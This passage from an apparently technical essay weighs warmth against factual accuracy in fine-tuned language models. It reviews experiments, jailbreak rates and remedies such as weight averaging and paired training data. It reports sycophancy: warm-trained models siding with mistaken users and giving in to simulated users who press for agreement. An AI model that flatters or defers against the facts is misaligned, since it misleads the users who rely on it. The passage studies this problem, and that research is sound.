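$$F = \tfrac{2}{41}t^2, \qquad W = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - t)^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

| Model | Warmth loss | Factual loss | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Where gradient projection stops (0.02, 0.63) | 0.91 | 0.02 | Yes |
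| After ordinary warmth training (1, 1) | 0 | 2.05 | No |
| Least damaging fully warm model (0.05, 1.95) | 0 | 0.195 | Yes |

Going from the first model to the last moves along the front, because warmth improves and factual accuracy gets worse. Going from the third to the last moves onto the front, which removes about 90% of the factual loss without reducing warmth. Shifting the front itself requires changing which combinations of losses are achievable. Suppose a larger model has a third weight, $z$, that adds to warmth and doesn't affect facts, so that $W = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y + z - 2)^2$. The model $(0, 0, 2)$ then has zero loss on both goals, so there is no longer a trade-off.

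One bad training run is not enough to locate the Pareto front, so the first and third rows alone do not establish that full warmth necessarily raises factual loss by 2.05.

### Accuracy losses that were not necessary

The prompting experiments by Shi and colleagues include a clear example of accuracy being lost unnecessarily. Their "extreme empathy" prompt and the Oxford warmth instructions both made models much more empathetic. On GPT-4o-mini, the extreme prompt scored 4.73 out of 5 for empathy and the Oxford instructions scored 4.34. On Llama-3.1-8B, the extreme prompt scored only slightly higher. Both models were also more accurate on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA with the extreme prompt, by up to 10 points.

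The extreme prompt therefore dominates the Oxford instructions on these four measures, but it wouldn't if we included GSM8K, where Llama solved far more problems with the Oxford instructions. Those instructions also call for an informal closeness that the empathy score may not capture. The more measures we include, the harder it is for one model to dominate another.

Fine-tuning can also leave a model off the Pareto front. After training on the unmodified ShareGPT replies, the DeepSeek model scored 3.19 for empathy. The version trained on warm replies scored 4.49 and did at least slightly better on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MedQA, GSM8K and MASK.

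### Matching the training data to the task

Changing the data tests premise 5 more directly. Shi and colleagues made two versions of their smaller, task-aligned dataset, whose questions came mostly from sources that matched their benchmarks. In one, GPT-4o answered every question warmly. In the other, it used the four adaptive tones (direct, firm, professional and warm), but the tone depended on the question's source, so only the mental-health questions, 17% of the set, got warm answers.

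The table shows each trained model's change from the original, in percentage points except for empathy, which is on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row is the share of opinion questions on which the model did not side with the user.

| Measure | Llama: warm | Llama: adaptive | Qwen3: warm | Qwen3: adaptive | DeepSeek: warm | DeepSeek: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.14 | +0.10 | −0.39 | −0.26 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
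| TriviaQA | 0 | +1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| MedQA | 0 | −4 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| MASK | −23 | −8 | −9 | +20 | −13 | −6 |
| Not siding with user | 0 | +5.9 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Warm training left Llama's accuracy unchanged on all three factual tests. Practice can't easily explain this for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, because neither supplied training questions. But Llama's empathy score rose by only 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on ShareGPT. Llama may have kept its accuracy because it barely became warmer, in which case it moved only a short way along the same Pareto front.

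How much warmer the warm Llama became is uncertain. The empathy test has only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health. On a broader set of questions, GPT-4o rated the warm Llama 0.60 on average and the original 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of replies with similar length and content, it picked the one that people found more empathetic only 57% of the time, counting near-ties as failures.

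The 23-point drop in Llama's MASK score is too large to be chance, so the warm model did lose something that matters for reliability. This dataset had no version without the warm tone, so the drop could have come from the warm replies or from the training itself.

Neither adaptive nor warm training dominates the other. Adaptive training did better on MASK, but the warm models matched or beat it on TruthfulQA and MedQA. Even after adaptive training's largest improvement, Llama still sided with the user on about 90% of opinion questions.

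Choosing the tone by source also meant that a worried user with a medical question would get a professional answer, and a mistaken user would get a firm one. The model therefore had few examples of replies that are both warm and corrective, which a sad and mistaken user needs.

### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Cheung and Yang used training data closer to those examples, although their aim was safety. They reasoned that in most empathetic training data, the assistant is warm and goes along with the user, so a model learns the two together. In a pilot experiment, they trained Llama on conversations grouped by high or low levels of each Big Five trait. The group with disagreeable users produced the safest model.

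They then had GPT-4o rewrite both sides of about 3,000 ShareGPT conversations. The user became skeptical and blunt, and the assistant stayed warm and calm without giving in. They compared this paired rewriting with the Oxford method, which makes only the assistant's replies warmer. The table shows the gain in a warmth score similar to the Oxford study's, the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded as jailbreaks, and the percentage of replies to a second set of adversarial prompts that were harmful.

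| Model | Warmth gain: Oxford | Warmth gain: paired | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: Oxford | Jailbreaks: paired | Harmful: original | Harmful: Oxford | Harmful: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.030 | 0.017 | 95.7 | 56.3 | 27.7 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 71.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.013 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.012 | 0.022 | 40.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 78.5 | 32.1 | 37.7 |
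| SmolLM3-3B | 0.008 | 0.009 | 38.0 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 67.2 | 76.6 | 62.3 |

The paired models were safer than the Oxford-style ones in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Qwen's harmful replies. Three of the eight differences remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, two of them for Llama. The paper's breakdown of Llama's jailbreaks by type of harm averages 51% for the paired model and 90% for the Oxford-style one. These averages conflict with the rates of 28% and 56%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

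SmolLM3 is the only model whose paired version dominated its Oxford-style version, since it was safer on both tests and no less warm. The paired Llama and Mistral models gained only about half as much warmth as their Oxford-style versions, so they may be safer partly because they are less warm.

In a second experiment, using mental-health conversations, the paired models were safer than the warm ones in all eight comparisons. Cheung and Yang do not report how warm those models were.

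The warmth score is a weak measure. Shi and colleagues tested a version that does not correct for length. The reply that people found more empathetic scored higher in only 31% of pairs, partly because short neutral replies tended to score well. Cheung and Yang divided the score by length, which should reduce this problem.

The cause of the safety gains is also uncertain. GPT-4o rewrote the assistant's replies under instructions to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement. A third version of the data kept the assistant's original replies and changed only the users. Training on it made all four models safer than training on the Oxford data did, but its assistant replies were also less warm. Without a version that left both sides unchanged, we can't tell whether the disagreeable users helped.

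The evaluation judged safety by searching replies for refusal keywords, so it counted a confused apology as safe. In one example, a user asks for torture methods, and the paired model replies that it is sorry but isn't sure what "to torture someone" means.

Cheung and Yang suggest that their data separates warmth from compliance inside the model. After training, the average cosine between the warmth and compliance directions was slightly lower with the paired data than with the Oxford data in three of the four models. In Llama, it was 0.026 rather than 0.029, and both values correspond to angles of more than 88 degrees. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain why jailbreaks were half as common. Cheung and Yang call this analysis exploratory.

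Cheung and Yang report only MMLU as a measure of factual reliability. Their paired models scored 1.5 to 3.9 points below the originals, and they give no scores for the Oxford-style models. The experiment suggests that better data can improve the trade-off between warmth and safety. Showing a model how to stay warm while disagreeing also applies naturally to users who state false beliefs, but Cheung and Yang did not test that case.

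### Averaging the weights of two models

Weight averaging looks for a better compromise after training has finished. If $\theta_0$ contains the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

In the two-parameter example, averaging the original and warm models equally gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The averaged model keeps 75% of the improvement in warmth loss. It also removes 75% of the factual damage, because damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance from the original model. If the damage came from a constant slope, going half as far would remove only half of it.

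Using different ratios for different weights can do better. Keeping $x$ at its original value and applying the full change to the other weight gives $(0, 1)$, which has the same warmth loss as $(0.5, 0.5)$ but a factual loss of 0.05 instead of 0.51. The lowest possible factual loss at that warmth loss is 0.049.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model they had trained to give helpful and harmless replies. As the model's reward rose, it got worse at reading comprehension and translation. Averaging gave better trade-offs than nearly all the other remedies they tested, which included early stopping, LoRA and penalties on weight changes.

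When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest third of the layers, both the reward and the other abilities improved, so the trained model cannot have been on the front. They then chose a separate averaging ratio for each third. For Zephyr-7B, this raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred its replies from 8.1% to 9.3%, and slightly improved its reading, common sense and translation scores. The gains are small, and they say their method does not fully eliminate the loss of earlier abilities.

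Later work has found similar improvements, though not on every measure. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which instruction tuning had made badly overconfident. For the two largest Gemma 3 models, the best mixture beat the instruction-tuned version by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was also better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was correct. But mixtures closer to the pretrained model were more toxic. Averaging a warm model with the released assistant, rather than with a pretrained model, should carry less of this risk.

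In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained one model to prefer helpful replies and another to prefer unhelpful ones. They subtracted the second model's weights from the first's, did the same for harmlessness, and added both differences to a base model. In three models, this produced more helpful but less harmless replies than an earlier averaging method, so neither method was better on both measures.

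The same technique could work for a persona, with the cold control as the opposite:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta\,(\theta_{\text{warm}} - \theta_{\text{cold}})$$

Subtracting the cold model's weights would cancel changes that both models learned from the same conversations, but not deference that only the warm model had learned.

Developers still use plain averaging. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averaged two specialist versions of a 35-billion-parameter model. The merged model beat both on two benchmarks, fell between them on a third, and did slightly worse than the better one on a fourth. The paper describes merging as a way to balance capabilities rather than a uniform improvement.

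### Training for two goals at once

A developer with preference data for both warmth and accuracy could train on both. The usual method minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, which may favor one goal at the other's expense. Chen and colleagues adjust each update to reduce this problem:

1. Compute the gradient of a DPO loss for each goal, and combine them into $g_0$ using the developer's chosen weights.
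2. Find the mixture of the gradients that would most help whichever goal is gaining least.
3. Limit each goal's share of that mixture to the weight the developer gave it, so that the correction doesn't favor a minor goal.
4. Scale the limited mixture $\tilde{G}$ and add it to the original gradient:

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

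They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and compared their method with two others at five weightings. The test most similar to warmth versus accuracy measured a summary's overall quality against its faithfulness to the post, because a polished summary may add things that the post does not support. Their method gave the best front in both models tested. The results on helpfulness and harmlessness were more mixed, and GPT-5.1 chose the other method's replies slightly more often in some comparisons.

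These results show that the simpler methods had not reached the best available compromises. They don't suggest that the new method can remove a real trade-off. Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as ordinary training on that loss does. The new method can find a better one of these points or reach one sooner, but the set of possible models is the same.

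### Conflicts that no optimizer can remove

In one of the Reddit datasets, the goals were quality and brevity. For 60% of the pairs, the summary that won on quality lost on brevity. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the first summary in such a pair. The two DPO losses are

$$L_1 = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad L_2 = -\log \sigma(-m)$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Any change in $m$ that lowers one loss raises the other, so the gradients for that pair are exactly opposed whatever the model's weights. If the developer gives the first goal a weight of 0.8, the best compromise for the pair is $\sigma(m) = 0.8$. A better optimizer can't change this.

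However, the labels conflict over two particular summaries, and a third could be both better and shorter. Persona data could have the same problem. If every pair contains a warm reply that agrees with a mistaken user and a cold reply that corrects them, labels for warmth and accuracy will always conflict. Adding a reply that is warm and correct would remove the conflict.

If the definition of warmth includes agreement, no reply to a mistaken user can be both accurate and as warm as possible. Suppose raters give up to 4 points for friendliness and 1 more for agreeing with what the user believes. A reply that corrects a mistaken user can then score at most 4, while a friendly reply that agrees can score 5. Neither better data nor a larger model would remove this trade-off, but it might be small. If one user in ten is mistaken, a model that is always accurate can average 4.9, compared with 5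 for one that agrees with everyone.

Much therefore depends on how human or model raters interpret "validation." The Oxford instructions told GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, which a reply can do while correcting their beliefs. Shi and colleagues' empathy judge gives its lowest score to replies that are "blunt, detached, or invalidating," but the scoring criteria don't specify what is being invalidated. A judge that applied "invalidating" to beliefs as well as feelings would penalize corrections, and RL with that judge would train the model to avoid them.

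*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring sycophancy and emotional validation separately. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat and says that their peers have just humiliated them for believing it. A good reply says firmly that the Earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. *FIGS* argues that an earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, can count such kindness as sycophancy. A developer who relied on that score could make a model colder and believe it had improved.

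Researchers tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. The models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. This is the most recent evidence that the trade-off persists in practice. But the results cover only those models and prompts, and the researchers chose many of the scenarios because another model had failed them.

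Definitions can't explain the warm models' extra errors on plain questions, however, because those users had stated no belief to contradict.

### Ranking the remedies

A warm model that stayed accurate with sad and mistaken users would refute premise 5, but none of these experiments looked for such a model. The table ranks the main remedies by how closely the evidence for them matches persona training and factual reliability.

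| Remedy | Closest test so far | Cost | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training replies suited to the task, including warm corrections | Persona training with factual tests | Rewriting the data | Honesty under pressure; situations missing from the data |
| RL on the model's own replies | Empathy training, with few factual tests | Generating and scoring replies throughout training | Anything the reward does not check, including truth |
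| A system prompt that puts accuracy first | Factual tests on models without persona training | Almost nothing | Strong warmth; agreement with users' opinions |
| Preventative steering | Training on sycophantic data, with MMLU | Extracting a persona vector | Some sycophancy; possibly refusals |
| Gradient projection | Safety training, with a test of factual recall | A reference set and about 60% more training time | Situations outside the reference set; the original model's errors |
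| Weight averaging | General preference training | Minutes, plus testing each ratio | Some of the warmth; the original model's errors |
| Conflict-aware preference training | Summaries and safety | Labels and a gradient for each goal | Pairs with opposed labels |
| Reducing the loss on confident conflicts (EAFT) | Mathematics training | Almost nothing | Confident errors; possibly the persona itself |

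Better training replies rank first because they have the most direct evidence and change the data that teaches the model to defer. RL has also produced much more supportive models, as in RLVER, but it ranks lower because factual recall fell in the one experiment that tested it. Gradient projection ranks above weight averaging because it preserved more factual accuracy and more safety when Sun and colleagues compared the two after safety training.

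The time each method takes would change the order in which a developer should try them. Averaging takes minutes once a warm model exists, so it makes sense to try it before retraining if the developer has access to the weights. Projection is worth its extra training time mainly if errors remain even when the training data includes enough warm corrections.
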